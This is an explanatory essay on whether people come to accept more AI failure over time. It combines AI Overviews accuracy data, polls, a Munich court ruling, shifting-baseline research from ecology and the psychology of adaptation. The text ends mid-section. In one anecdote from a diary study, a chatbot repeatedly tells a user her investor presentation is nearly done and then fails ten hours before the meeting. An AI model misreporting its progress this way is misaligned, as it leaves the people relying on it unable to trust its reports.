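# Do people come to accept more failure from AI with each generation?

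## What would it mean for people to accept more AI failure over time?

Anyone who keeps using an artificial intelligence (AI) system puts up with some mistakes, but how many people will accept can change over the years. One worry is that people will gradually accept more. Ecologists have found that people tend to see the natural conditions they grew up with as normal, so each generation may expect less of a declining environment. People who grow up with error-prone AI might likewise come to expect errors. But as AI improves, people may instead become less tolerant of the mistakes that remain.

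Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries it began placing at the top of its search results in 2024, are a useful example. Late in 2025 Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. He got an overview saying there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, just above a newspaper headline about it. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports this incident and a test of how common such errors are. The AI start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a widely used set of factual questions. It found the overviews accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Google objected that the question set contains errors and does not resemble what people actually search for.

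The acceptable failure rate is the share of uses in which a person or institution will put up with an error or harm of a given kind. If the 91% figure is accurate, about one answer in eleven is wrong, and anyone who finds that acceptable has an acceptable failure rate of at least 9% for this product. A standard loosens when this rate rises and tightens when it falls.

The words "of a given kind" matter because one kind of failure can become more common while another becomes less common. Oumi also found that the share of accurate overviews linking to pages that did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56% over the same months. So the February product was better for a reader who minds wrong answers but worse for one who wants to check the answers.

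### Rates and totals

The total number of failures can rise even as the failure rate falls. A system that errs in 10% of one million uses makes 100,000 errors. If the rate drops to 1% while use grows to 100 million, the system makes one million errors, ten times as many, although each use is a tenth as likely to fail.

The Times article did this kind of multiplication for Google. With more than five trillion searches a year, an error rate of about 10% comes to tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That calculation assumes every search produces an overview, but The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) points out that not every search does. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found overviews on 13.7% of 55,393 trending queries. At February's 9% error rate, applying that share lowers the hourly total from about 51 million to about 7 million. The lower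 figure is still rough, because trending queries are not a representative sample of all searches.

The data scientist David Bader told The Deep View that the scale should worry people more than the accuracy rate. That is reasonable when considering the whole public, but it does not show whether total errors are rising or falling. Google's chief executive said in July 2025 that AI Overviews had more than two billion monthly users, and by May 2026 the company put the figure at more than 2.5 billion, according to Fortune (2026). If each user saw about as many overviews as before, total errors fell, because the number of users grew by a quarter while errors per answer dropped by two-fifths. The total is still far higher than before 2024, when the product did not exist.

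The Decoder noted that the Oumi test does not show whether people would have found better answers in ordinary search results, which also contain mistakes. The harm that overviews add is the difference between the errors people now read and the errors they would have read otherwise, which nobody has measured here.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a single answer needs to know the error rate. A regulator also has reason to care about the total number of errors. If the public keeps accepting a 10% error rate while use grows a hundredfold, it has not loosened its standard in the sense defined above, but it lives with a hundred times as many errors.

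### Stated, practised and official standards

Where would one look to find out what people accept? The obvious thing is to ask them, and what they answer is their stated standard. In August 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked people who had come across AI summaries in search results how far they trusted them. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 53% had at least some trust in the information and only 6% trusted it a lot. (Trust is a stand-in. Pew did not ask how many wrong answers in a hundred would be too many.)

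What people put up with in practice can be quite different from what they say. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* reports that 60% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they read the summaries. The gap between words and conduct can also widen. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* describes a Quinnipiac University poll in which the share of Americans using AI for research rose from 37% to 51%. The share who trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time was 21%, virtually unchanged since April 2025. The rise in use may mean that Americans' standard has loosened, even though their answers about trust barely changed.

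Use is weak evidence of acceptance. An AI overview appears at the top of the search page whether or not anyone wanted it. Someone who reads it and never notices an error has put up with the error only in a weak sense, and someone who reads it and then opens three of the links has hardly put up with it at all. Better evidence of the standard people apply in practice would be whether they check more, use the system for less, or stop using it after a failure they know about.

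Laws and institutions set official standards, which need not follow public opinion or habit. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich granted a publishing house an interim injunction against Google after an AI Overview wrongly described the publisher as running subscription scams. The ruling is stricter than earlier ones, as Vetrugno (2026) explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* German courts had treated a search engine as an intermediary, liable for other people's content only after being notified of a manifest infringement. The Munich court reasoned that an overview contains new statements, some of which appear in none of the pages it cites, so Google is directly liable for them. It also rejected the defense that users have a duty to verify what they read. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the court found the disclaimer under each overview,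 which tells people to double-check, insufficient. Google has said it will appeal.

The Munich standard doesn't set an acceptable error rate. A business defamed by an AI Overview can sue no matter how accurate the other overviews are. Other official standards do set a rate, or require a system to perform at least as well as something else, such as a human driver. Americans express lukewarm trust in AI Overviews but read them anyway, and a German court tolerates less failure than either their stated trust or their use would suggest. The claim that "people accept more failure" could be true for one kind of standard and false for another, so anyone making it has to specify which one they mean.

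### Drift and justified revision

Accepting more failure than before is often sensible. Suppose a shop owner once used a chatbot only to polish emails and would have dropped it if one email in twenty came out wrong. The same chatbot now does the bookkeeping in minutes, and the owner accepts one error in ten. This is a justified revision, because the chatbot is more useful to the owner than before and bad entries are quick to spot and fix. Drift is a change in a standard that nobody decided on and that new facts about benefits, drawbacks or alternatives do not explain. The owner's change would be drift if none of those had changed and the owner had accepted more errors only because they had come to feel ordinary.

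The two are hard to separate in practice. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Google, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025 through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. One participant, a business owner they call Rhonda, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt she had gained far more from it over time, including help in recognizing spiritual abuse and leaving a religious cult. Another participant, a medical student, was not bothered by receiving investment advice based on an invented figure, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

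Rhonda's reasoning looks like a justified revision of her standard, since she weighs a failure against a benefit. But she is relying on a perceived benefit, and Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling more capable may not lead to material gains or lasting skill. A real gain would be a good reason for her tolerance, but if the gain is mostly a feeling, her standard has changed more than the facts have, and some of her tolerance begins to look like drift. The study cannot show which is true, and because it has no earlier measurement of the same people, it cannot show that their tolerance changed at all.

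Drift could also spread from person to person. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) describes how this might happen in a family. One member relies on AI more, checks its answers less, and passes them on with confidence. Gradually the whole household, including those who never use AI, comes to treat less checking as normal. If this happens in many households, less checking becomes normal across the population. This proposed mechanism is plausible, but there is no evidence for it yet.

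The same distinction applies when standards tighten. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two AI models without knowing which models they are. Between May 2023 and August 2024, voters became more likely to reject both answers from the same pair of unchanged models. Chen and colleagues call this drift. But if voters had learned from better models that better answers were available, at least part of the change is revision by the definition used here, because it came from a new fact about the alternatives. Chen and colleagues make a similar allowance, writing that where users' needs have really risen, a current measure of satisfaction should reflect it.

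### Age, period and cohort

The worry borrowed from ecology is about generations, which are hard to study. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 72% of adults under 30 said they read AI search summaries, compared with 38% of those 65 and older. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that adults under 30 are also more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society and themselves. Their greater use of AI summaries may therefore not mean that they are a more accepting generation.

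Even without that complication, the comparison would not show a difference between generations. A 20-year-old and a 60-year-old who answered in 2026 differ in both age and birth year (roughly 2006 and 1966). People may be tolerant of errors at 20 and become stricter as they take on dependents and mortgages. That would be an age effect, and today's 20-year-olds would become less tolerant as they got older. Or people born around 2006 may be more tolerant and stay so for life, which would be a cohort effect (a birth cohort is everyone born in the same years). There are also period effects, which are changes that reach people of all ages at the same time, such as a scandal or a much better product.

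Repeating the survey does not fully separate the effects of age, birth year and survey year, because birth year always equals survey year minus age, so none of the three can change while the other two stay fixed. Suppose, for example, that 20-year-olds in 2026 accept a 10% failure rate and 60-year-olds accept 6%, and that researchers ask again in 2036. In the cohort account below, each birth year accepts 0.1 percentage points more than the one before it, and nobody changes over a lifetime. In the age-and-period account, birth year has no effect, but people lose 0.1 points of tolerance with each year of age and gain 0.1 points with each calendar year.

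| Survey year and age | Birth year | Cohort account | Age-and-period account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, age 20 | 2006 | 10% | 10% |
| 2026, age 60 | 1966 | 6% | 6% |
| 2036, age 20 | 2016 | 11% | 10% + 1 = 11% |
| 2036, age 30 | 2006 | 10% | 9% + 1 = 10% |
| 2036, age 60 | 1976 | 7% | 6% + 1 = 7% |

The columns match in every row and would keep matching however many surveys followed, but only the cohort account describes a shifting generational baseline. To choose between the accounts, researchers have to add an assumption from outside the survey, such as that tolerance stops changing with age after 30. Sudden breaks are easier to interpret than steady trends. If people of every age became stricter in the year of a scandal, no combination of steady age and cohort trends could explain the jump.

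For AI, "generation" can also mean an arrival cohort, the people who began using a technology at the same time, whatever their ages. A 20-year-old and a 60-year-old who both first tried a chatbot in 2026 belong to the same cohort. If the first AI people use sets what they regard as normal, their arrival date may matter more than their birth date. Arrival cohorts have the same arithmetic problem as birth cohorts, since time spent using the technology equals today's date minus the arrival date. Chen and colleagues compared people's first recorded votes on Chatbot Arena and found that later arrivals judged the same models more harshly. But everyone's first vote falls on their arrival date, so this comparison alone cannot show whether later cohorts were stricter or everyone had become stricter by then.

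### What a finding of loosening would have to show

To show that later cohorts accept more AI failure, researchers would need to know each person's cohort, have people judge the same failure at different dates, and hold the benefits constant. Each of these conditions is hard to meet.

Most ordinary complaints and ratings can't show how people's reactions to the same failure change, because companies change the model behind a product's name. Chen and colleagues therefore used only models with fixed versions, but the votes they studied were still ambiguous. In their model of a vote, a person has a threshold, the quality an answer must reach to be acceptable, and rejects both answers when the better one falls short of it. With the models fixed, rejections can rise because the threshold went up, because people read more closely and noticed more flaws, or because something else, such as harder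 questions, made the answers worse.

If people reject fewer AI answers over time, they might be noticing the errors but minding them less, or they might have stopped noticing them. These two problems probably call for different remedies. To tell them apart, researchers could save a set of answers with known flaws and show it to new raters every few years, asking whether they noticed the flaw before asking whether they would accept the answer.

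Holding benefits constant means giving every rater the same task, with the same stakes and the same effort needed to fix a mistake. Researchers cannot control what else the raters have used in the meantime. To address this, Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment that exposes some people to stronger AI and others to weaker AI, then has both groups rate the same saved answers.

Existing records mostly don't show which cohort people belong to. The Chatbot Arena log contains no ages, and it identifies voters by network address, which a household or an office may share. Birth cohorts that grew up with chatbots are also still too young to study as adults. Children born in 2022, when ChatGPT reached the public, turn four in 2026, so nobody can survey them as adults for well over a decade.

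## What does research on shifting environmental baselines show?

The idea that each generation takes a poorer environment as normal comes from fisheries research. In a one-page note published in 1995, the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that scientists in his field tend to judge a fish stock against the numbers and species they saw when their careers began. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. Suppose a stock falls from 100,000 tonnes to 50,000 during one scientist's career, and from 50,000 to 25,000 during the next one's. Each scientist sees a loss of half, although the stock has fallen by three-quarters since the first one started.

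The psychologist Peter Kahn described something similar in children, which he called environmental generational amnesia. In his account, people take the natural world of their childhood as the norm and measure later damage against it. A child who grows up beside a dirty river may not think of it as dirty. In his note, Pauly argued for the idea but did not test it, and later researchers had to work out what would count as evidence.

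### What counts as a shifted baseline

Older and younger people disagree about many things, so a difference in what they say about nature is weak evidence by itself of a shifting baseline. Sarah Papworth and colleagues set two conditions in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009): the environment must have changed, and the changes people perceive must be consistent with the biological records. If perceptions then differ by age or experience, a baseline may have shifted.

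Papworth and colleagues also distinguished two ways that people lose knowledge of past conditions. In generational amnesia, younger people don't know what conditions used to be like because they never saw them and nobody told them. In personal amnesia, people forget what they saw themselves and assume that things have always been as they are now. Older people could correct the younger ones' generational amnesia, but not if they have forgotten the earlier conditions themselves.

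The team looked for both in Cherry Burton, a village in Yorkshire. According to Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), they asked 50 residents to name the village's three most common birds in 2006 and 20 years earlier, and checked their answers. Young and old were equally good at naming the current birds, but older residents were better at naming the earlier ones. Villagers who thought nothing had changed were more likely to name birds that are common now, which was a sign of personal amnesia as well.

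The residents also said whether four familiar species had become more or less common. Older residents were more accurate about three of them: the house sparrow and the starling, which had declined, and the wood pigeon, which had increased. Not knowing the past can therefore hide an improvement as well as a decline.

### What the 2024 review found

A study of one village cannot show how common shifting baseline syndrome is. Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, searched for quantitative studies that compared people's views of the environment by age or years of experience. They included 73 studies from 30 countries, with 77 separate measures of perception. Some measured what conditions people regarded as normal or healthy, and others measured how much people thought conditions had changed.

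The studies differed too much for Soga and Gaston to average the results, so they counted votes. Each measure got one vote, based on whether older or younger people held the higher baseline, regardless of the size or statistical significance of the difference. A measure with several results, such as one for each of ten fish species, counted as unclear unless more than 70% of them pointed the same way. Soga and Gaston then excluded the unclear measures and calculated how likely the remaining split would be if each vote were decided by a coin toss.

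Of the 77 measures, 64 had a clear direction, and older people had the higher baseline in 55 of those 64 (85.9%, 95% confidence interval 75.0% to 93.4%). Sixty-four coin tosses would produce a split that uneven far less than once in a million tries.

| Environmental context | Measures | Older people hold higher baseline | Unclear or conflicting | Younger people hold higher baseline | Older higher, as share of clear results |
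|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 42 | 24 | 11 | 7 | 77.4% |
| Natural resource depletion | 23 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 95.7% |
| Environmental degradation | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 85.7% |
| Biodiversity loss | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | too few to test |
| All | 77 | 55 | 13 | 9 | 85.9% |

The 85.9% figure leaves out the unclear cases. With those included, older people held the higher baseline in 71% of all 77 measures, and in 57% of those on climate change. The result for environmental degradation is based on only seven measures, so it could easily be chance.

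Counting each study as one vote also hides the size of the differences, because a tiny difference counts as much as a huge one. Soga and Gaston describe a study in Alaska in which the share of people who perceived worsening water quality and supply was over 70% lower among younger generations than among older ones. In Italy, the youngest fishers regarded over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest fishers did. Other studies found almost no difference between generations.

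### How far to trust the evidence

All the studies were cross-sectional. Researchers compared people of different ages at a single point in time, so they could not separate the effect of age from the effect of birth year. Soga and Gaston found no studies that followed a population over time and say such studies are needed.

Asking people about change has a more basic problem, which is that older people have had longer to see it. Suppose a fish stock has been shrinking by 2% a year for decades. Someone who has fished for 40 years has seen it fall by 55%, and someone who started five years ago has seen it fall by 10%. If both report this accurately, the older fisher reports more change, and the study counts as evidence of a shifted baseline. But the younger fisher may know from a parent or a book that there used to be far more fish. Soga and Gaston acknowledge that asking about change is the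 more indirect approach, but their total of 55 combines both approaches.

Older people may also misremember and perceive a change where there was little or none. Most of the studies did not give precise enough information about past conditions to check this, so it is uncertain whether they meet Papworth's second condition. Soga and Gaston think misremembering had little effect on their result, because almost all the studies took place where the environment really was deteriorating. That is a good reason to believe older people about the direction of change, but a weaker one for believing them about its size.

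Loose criteria can make shifting baseline syndrome look better established than it is. In *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research*, Hanazaki, Herbst and colleagues (2013) reviewed 84 studies of what people of different ages know about useful plants. They counted a study as evidence if younger people knew less and either local people or the researchers mentioned that natural resources were becoming scarcer. 54% of the studies met both criteria, though the evidence of scarcity was usually anecdotal. The reviewers point out that learning takes time. Older people would therefore probably know more plants even in a forest that had never changed.

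It is also unclear how well the findings apply to the general public. Sixty of the 77 measures in Soga and Gaston's review came from farmers, fishers and others in primary industries, whose income depends on noticing changes to the land or sea. Among the other groups, 12 of the 14 clear results were in the same direction, which is encouraging, but the number of results is small. The average study scored 2.0 out of 5 for quality, and only half accounted for any other factor, such as gender, that might explain a difference between ages.

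Soga and Gaston also suspect that some fisheries researchers who found no differences by age or experience did not get their results published. The idea of shifting baselines began in fisheries, and researchers in that field often set out specifically to look for such differences. Missing results could help explain why resource depletion, a category made up largely of fisheries studies, has 22 votes out of 23. Fish stocks have also fallen steeply, so the effect may be stronger there.

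Publication bias may also have hidden upward shifts, in which younger people hold the higher baseline. Only nine measures showed this pattern, and most of those results were not statistically significant. Soga and Gaston write that baselines can in theory move upward, but that they cannot tell whether such shifts are rare, unstudied or unpublished. They call for research in places where the environment is improving. Almost all the existing studies come from places in decline, so we can learn very little from the nine results about what happens when conditions get better.

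### From forgetting to accepting

The review also does not cover what people will accept. Soga and Gaston left out studies that measured only people's support for environmental action, to keep perceptions separate from attitudes. This was sensible, but it means that the 55 votes are about what people remember or regard as normal, and someone can believe that a half-empty bay is normal and still want more fish in it.

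People talk about the weather when it surprises them, so their posts can be used to study how they react to unusual temperatures. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) used 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with what had been usual there in 1981–1990. Because some counties had already had years of unusual temperatures that were new to others, they could estimate how much people's reactions faded with repetition.

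After about five years of repeated unusual cold, people no longer remarked on it. Remarks about hot, humid weather seemed to decline even faster, though that estimate is less precise. People appeared to base their sense of normal weather on conditions two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the most recent of those years. Moore and colleagues applied this moving baseline to projections for the rest of the century under high greenhouse gas emissions. They found that about a quarter of years would still seem cooler than expected, despite the steep warming.

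To check whether people had stopped commenting because they had adapted, for instance by buying air conditioners, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold and humid heat still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperature. In the terms used here, this looks more like drift than justified revision, because the harm was still there. But people who no longer post about the cold have not necessarily accepted it, and may still want the city to do something about it.

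Five years is much shorter than a human generation, so the same people can change their view of what is normal. Moore and colleagues add that the finding covers only average temperatures, and that people may find it harder to get used to storms, floods and wildfires.

McClenachan, Matsuura and colleagues came closer to measuring acceptance in *Shifted Baselines Reduce Willingness to Pay for Conservation* (2018), a study of coral reefs. They asked 422 residents of Okinawa, Japan, how the local reefs had changed over the past ten years, then had them choose between possible futures, with and without a protected area, at different monthly costs. Based on these choices, residents who had perceived a decline in reef health would pay an estimated $256.80 a year for a protected area that increased coral and fish by 30% and cut coastal development by 30%, while the rest would pay $102.50.

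This fits the theory that people who don't notice a loss will do less to reverse it. The same result would also appear if people who care about reefs both watch them more closely and are more willing to pay for them. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and it compared people who had noticed different things over one decade, not people from different generations.

Two British studies suggest the effect depends on who is judging. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, asked the public about long-term changes in ten bird species and found evidence of the syndrome. Jones (2021), in *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, reports that the syndrome also affected how much the public thought declining species needed conservation.

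The results were different for people who manage bird populations. For *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?*, Jones, Turvey and Papworth (2021) interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers in England about six species. More and less experienced people gave similar answers about how many birds there were, how many there could be at most, and how many there should be. A study this small can easily miss a real difference, but Jones and colleagues think the differences they found were too small to matter much in practice, even if a larger study confirmed them. The answers about how many birds there should be are the closest thing in this research to an official standard, and less experienced people did not seem to give lower numbers. This may be because managers can consult bird counts from before their own careers began.

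### Communities that remember

Stories, like written records, can keep a baseline from shifting. *Shifted baselines and the policy placebo effect in conservation* (Lovell, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier research on the Caribbean islands of Curaçao and Bonaire, where fishers' baselines had not shifted because their communities passed down stories of plentiful catches. Scuba divers there had no such stories and thought the reefs and fish were healthier than they really were.

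Something similar may explain a result from northeastern Brazil. In *Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome*, da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues (2026) compared two farming communities, one beside a badly degraded forest and one beside a forest that a sugarcane company monitors and protects. They asked residents whether each of ten medicinal plants had become more or less available since childhood or since they first came across it. If degradation shifts baselines, the answers should have differed by age, especially beside the degraded forest, but they did not differ significantly in either community.

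Da Silva and colleagues suggest that older residents keep the baseline from shifting by teaching younger ones about the plants, but also note that many of the species grow in small orchards, where people still see them. Even so, some older age groups could name more medicinal plants than younger ones. Because the study included only one community of each kind, it cannot show that the state of the forest makes no difference.

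Children in Borneo seem to know about a past they never saw. In *Through the Eyes of Children*, Pellier, Wells and colleagues (2014) had groups of children in 22 villages draw their local forest as it is now or as it would be in 15 years. The more a village's surroundings had changed from the original forest, the more decline the children expected, including less forest, fewer kinds of animals and more natural disasters. They conclude that shifted baselines did not feature strongly among these children. The children clearly did not regard a damaged forest as the natural state, though the drawings don't show whether adults would have described a richer past.

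### Do the conditions hold for AI?

Papworth's first condition is that something has really changed. AI has changed, but its error on a given task has mostly fallen, whereas the ecological studies come almost entirely from places where conditions were getting worse. When a system is improving, a shifting baseline should make each new cohort of users stricter. Someone who first used Google's AI Overviews after their accuracy improved might take the new level as normal and be annoyed by anything worse, while someone who remembers the earlier version might be more forgiving. People who joined Chatbot Arena later do vote more harshly, which fits this prediction but has other possible explanations.

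The second condition, that perceptions agree with the records, is harder to meet because people often can't tell when an AI's answer is wrong, whereas a fisher can see that a net is empty. If errors become harder to spot, people may believe that AI has improved more than it has, and so accept more failure than they realize without having forgotten anything. Distinguishing this from a shifted baseline requires records of both how often the system failed and what people thought.

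Any difference between newer and more experienced users would also be hard to detect, because even ChatGPT's earliest users have only about four years of experience with it. Jones found that when participants have lived through similar amounts of change, researchers may need up to 45% more of them to have the same chance of detecting an effect. But Moore and colleagues' results suggest that people can stop remarking on something within a few years, and that this can happen to everyone, not just newcomers. If people get used to AI errors as they do to weather, small frequent errors would become unremarkable sooner than a rare disaster.

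The worry about shifting baselines in ecology applies to AI only where something is getting worse. Sourcing may be one example, since it got worse in Google's AI Overviews even as their accuracy improved. People who start using them now could come to see loosely related links as normal citations.

Another candidate is the total number of errors, which can grow while the error rate falls. This is perhaps the closest parallel to a fish stock, because it concerns the condition of something everyone shares. People who grow up with many machine-written mistakes in circulation may not know there used to be fewer, even if each system they use is better than the one before.

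AI may also replace something that worked better. A company might swap its telephone staff for a chatbot that fails more often. The chatbot may improve every year, so anyone who compares it with last year's version would see progress, but customers who never spoke to the staff would not know what they had lost. They would be like the Caribbean divers, while older customers would be more like the fishers. To find out whether the baseline had shifted, researchers would need to know how often the staff made mistakes, and would have to ask both groups what they expect from a helpline, not just from a chatbot.

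## How does experience change what people accept?

After about five years of unusual cold, people on Twitter had stopped commenting on it. Psychologists have studied this kind of adjustment for decades, usually with simpler things such as weights and colored dots. Their experiments suggest several ways that experience with AI could change how much failure people accept. Most can loosen or tighten people's standards, depending on whether failures are becoming more or less common.

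### Judging against what came before

Someone who has been lifting heavy boxes all morning will call a medium-sized box light, while someone who has been sorting envelopes will call it heavy. In *Adaptation-Level Theory* (1964), the American psychologist Harry Helson proposed that past and present experiences combine into a weighted average, the adaptation level, which feels neutral. Things above it seem heavy or loud, and things below it seem light or quiet.

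People judge an AI's performance in a new case against a reference level formed by their experience. If a chatbot used to get one answer in ten wrong, its users will probably be pleased with one in twenty, while people used to one in a hundred probably won't be.

A simple rule shows what would happen if reference levels worked like a running average:

R(next) = R + k(x − R)

R is the failure rate a person expects, x is the failure rate they experience in the next period, and k is the share of the gap between R and x that they close in that period. The rule and the value of k used below (0.3) are only illustrations.

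Suppose someone expects a failure rate of 10% and the system improves to 2%. The reference level moves by 30% of the 8-point gap, or 2.4 points, and falls to 7.6%. Over the next two periods it falls to 5.9% and then 4.7%. If the person instead expects 2% and the system worsens to 10%, the reference level rises to 4.4%, then 6.1%, then 7.3%. The rule therefore predicts that people will accept less failure when systems improve and more when they get worse.

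Newcomers to AI have no earlier version to compare with. If they take the current failure rate as normal, they accept from the start a rate that long-time users are still coming to accept.

| Periods since the change | System improves to 2%: long-time user expects | System improves to 2%: newcomer expects | System worsens to 10%: long-time user expects | System worsens to 10%: newcomer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
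| 0 | 10% | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 2% | 4.4% | 10% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2% | 6.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 2% | 7.3% | 10% |

Newcomers are stricter than long-time users when the system has improved and more lenient when it has got worse. Their arrival also speeds up change across the whole population. If newcomers replace a fifth of the improved system's users in each period, the average reference level falls from 10% to 6.5%, then 4.5%, then 3.4%. If existing users never adjusted (k = 0), it would still fall, but only to 8.4%, then 7.1%, then 6.1%. That slower fall is equivalent to what Papworth and colleagues called generational amnesia, while adjustment by existing users is closer to personal amnesia.

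Newcomers' expectations may not start at the current failure rate. Someone who has never used a chatbot may expect it to be as reliable as a calculator, or as unreliable as it sounds in the newspapers.

An average also leaves out how varied a person's experience has been. In 1965 Allen Parducci, another American psychologist, proposed that people judge a case both by where it falls between the best and worst they have seen and by how it ranks among all of them. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor (2025) describe this theory, called range-frequency theory, as an influential explanation of why people change the boundaries of a category.

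Suppose a user scores the flaws in AI answers from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst they have seen). An answer's overall badness is the average of its place in that range and its rank, which is the share of other answers that are less flawed. An answer that scores 5 is halfway along the range, at 0.5. If half of the other answers are less flawed, its rank and overall badness are also 0.5. If serious errors then become rare, so that 90% of the other answers are less flawed, its rank rises to 0.9 and its overall badness to 0.7. The same answer now seems worse, even though the best and worst answers the user has seen have not changed.

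### From common to normal to acceptable

A reference level describes what people expect, which is not always what they will accept. Falling expectations loosen a standard only if people go from thinking a failure is common to thinking it is acceptable.

The word "normal" covers both what is average and what is ideal. Bear and Knobe (2016), in *Normality*, asked 92 people online about 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day. About a third of the participants estimated the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount, and the rest gave the normal amount. For computer crashes in a month, the mean answers were 4.78 for the average, 0.50 for the ideal and 1.60 for normal. In 14 of the 20 cases, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal.

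Bear and Knobe tested whether people learn what is normal in this way by inventing a hunting tool called a stagnar. They showed participants 100 stagnars of various lengths, one at a time, each with a grade for how well it worked. Both the average length and the best-graded length influenced what participants called a normal stagnar. So if AI errors became more frequent, the number people consider normal would probably rise, but by less than the actual number, as long as people still thought there should be almost none.

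What people consider ideal does not always influence their judgments much. Participants guessed that 27.6% of middle school students suffer bullying, thought the ideal was 2.3%, and gave 27.3% as normal. Presumably few of them found that much bullying acceptable. The ideal also mattered much less when Bear and Knobe asked a new group whether various amounts were large or small. They estimated that people start to consider the number of computer crashes large at 3.82 a month, which is much closer to what people think is average than to what they think is ideal. Whether people say that an AI system makes "a lot" of mistakes may therefore depend mostly on how many they think such systems usually make.

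Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, found that how common a behavior is consistently affects how moral people judge it to be. Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge various behaviors, told them that either 20% or 80% of people behaved that way, and asked again. Participants who heard 80% rated the behavior as more moral than before, and those who heard 20% rated it as less moral. The higher figure changed their views more. If the same is true of AI, learning that a failure is common would loosen people's standards more than learning that it is rare would tighten them.

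The link between seeing a behavior as common and seeing it as moral also appears outside the laboratory. In the European Values Study, more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated eight questionable behaviors, such as cheating on taxes. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* reports that respondents who thought a behavior was frequent tended to find it more justified. The survey cannot show which belief came first. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas found in experiments that people infer each belief from the other, so those who approve of something may also assume that many others do it.

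These studies are about what people do, and a chatbot's wrong answer is not quite the same thing. But releasing a chatbot that invents sources is something companies do, and passing on its answers unchecked is something users do. If most companies and most users behave this way, each of them may seem to be doing nothing wrong. (Within organizations, sociologists call a similar slide the normalization of deviance.)

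### Hearing about the same wrong again

Standards might also loosen while AI is improving, simply because people keep hearing about the same failures. The psychologist Daniel Effron calls this the moral repetition effect. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments in which 3,301 participants judged a wrongdoing less harshly, and thought the wrongdoer deserved less punishment, if they had already read the same description of it.

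Participants in those experiments gave their judgments soon after reading. In *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023) tested whether the effect also occurs in everyday life. They texted 607 American adults five headlines a day for 15 days. Eight of the headlines described invented corporate wrongdoing, such as a messaging app using people's photos to build a facial recognition database for the FBI and CIA. On the 16th day, participants rated how unethical the behavior was in these eight headlines and in eight new ones, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 79.40 for the familiar wrongdoings and 80.85 for the new ones.

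That difference of about 1.4 points is half the size of the effect in comparable laboratory studies, and people still strongly condemned what they had read about. The first few repetitions also accounted for most of the effect. In Pillai and colleagues' model, seeing a headline a second time lowered its rating by about half a point, while a 16th viewing lowered it by only a twentieth of a point.

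The main reason seems to be that people get less angry each time. When Effron told participants to base their judgments on reason rather than emotion, the effect disappeared. An official who has to justify a decision in writing might therefore be less affected than someone scrolling through the news, though the experiments did not test officials.

Repetition can also make a wrong seem worse, if it shows that many other people are outraged. In *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, Brady and Effron (2025) ran five experiments in which 3,939 people read about the same wrongdoing from several different sources. According to the paper's online supplement, which covers two of the experiments, repetition lowered ratings by 1.87 points when the headlines came from different news outlets and by 3.09 points when different social media users had shared them. In another experiment,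 the researchers told participants that each familiar wrongdoing had drawn over a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled participants' feelings, but it no longer reduced their condemnation.

The closest AI equivalent to the experiment by Pillai and colleagues is a single notorious chatbot failure that people read about many times. People who follow AI news see something more like a series of different failures, and the effect of that is less clear. Pillai and colleagues expect people to become desensitized even when the descriptions of a single wrongdoing vary, but they have not tested this, and a series of separate wrongdoings would differ even more from their experiment.

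### When failures become rare

People may also change what they count as a failure. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colors ran from very purple to very blue. The share of dots from the blue end of the range stayed at half for some students but fell from half to 6% for the others, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

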